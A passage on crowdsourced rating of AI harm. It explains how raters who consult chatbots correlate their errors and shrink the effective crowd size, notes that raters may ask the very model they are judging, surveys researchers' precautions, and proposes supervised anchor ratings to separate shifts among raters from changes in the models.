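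25 / (1 + 24 × 0.15) ≈ 5.4

The crowd of 25 is therefore about as precise as five or six independent people. Lowering the threshold to four reports doesn't solve this. If each independent reader has a 20% chance of noticing a new harm, 25 readers have a 77% chance of producing at least four reports. If ten of them rely on a chatbot that misses the harm, the other 15 have only a 35% chance of doing so. If the chatbot instead wrongly flags something as harmful, those ten readers file matching reports that look like strong agreement.

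Raters might even consult the model they are supposed to judge. If the woman gets an answer from it that her messages to her sister are fair and measured, a rater who asks it about the transcript may well get the same answer.

Of the 44 researchers who had seen AI-written answers, most had expected them and 31 had taken precautions. The most common precaution was a warning not to use AI, and about a third of the 31 had disabled copying and pasting. Neither stops someone from reading a chatbot's answer on a phone and typing it in. Strict rules could exclude people who use a chatbot only to correct their grammar, including some who write in a second language and may know about harms that others miss. For open proposals, organisers could allow help with wording, ask people to disclose it, and follow up with questions about what they saw for themselves.

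Raters' use of chatbots also makes it harder to separate changes in the raters from changes in the models. June's raters may have judged January's transcripts more leniently because the chatbot they consulted had been updated. To check for this, a small supervised group could rate the same anchor items in both months without AI. If the share of items rated harmful fell from 12% to 9% in the online crowd but stayed level in the supervised group, the developer should suspect how the online crowd was working before concluding that people had become more tolerant of harm.
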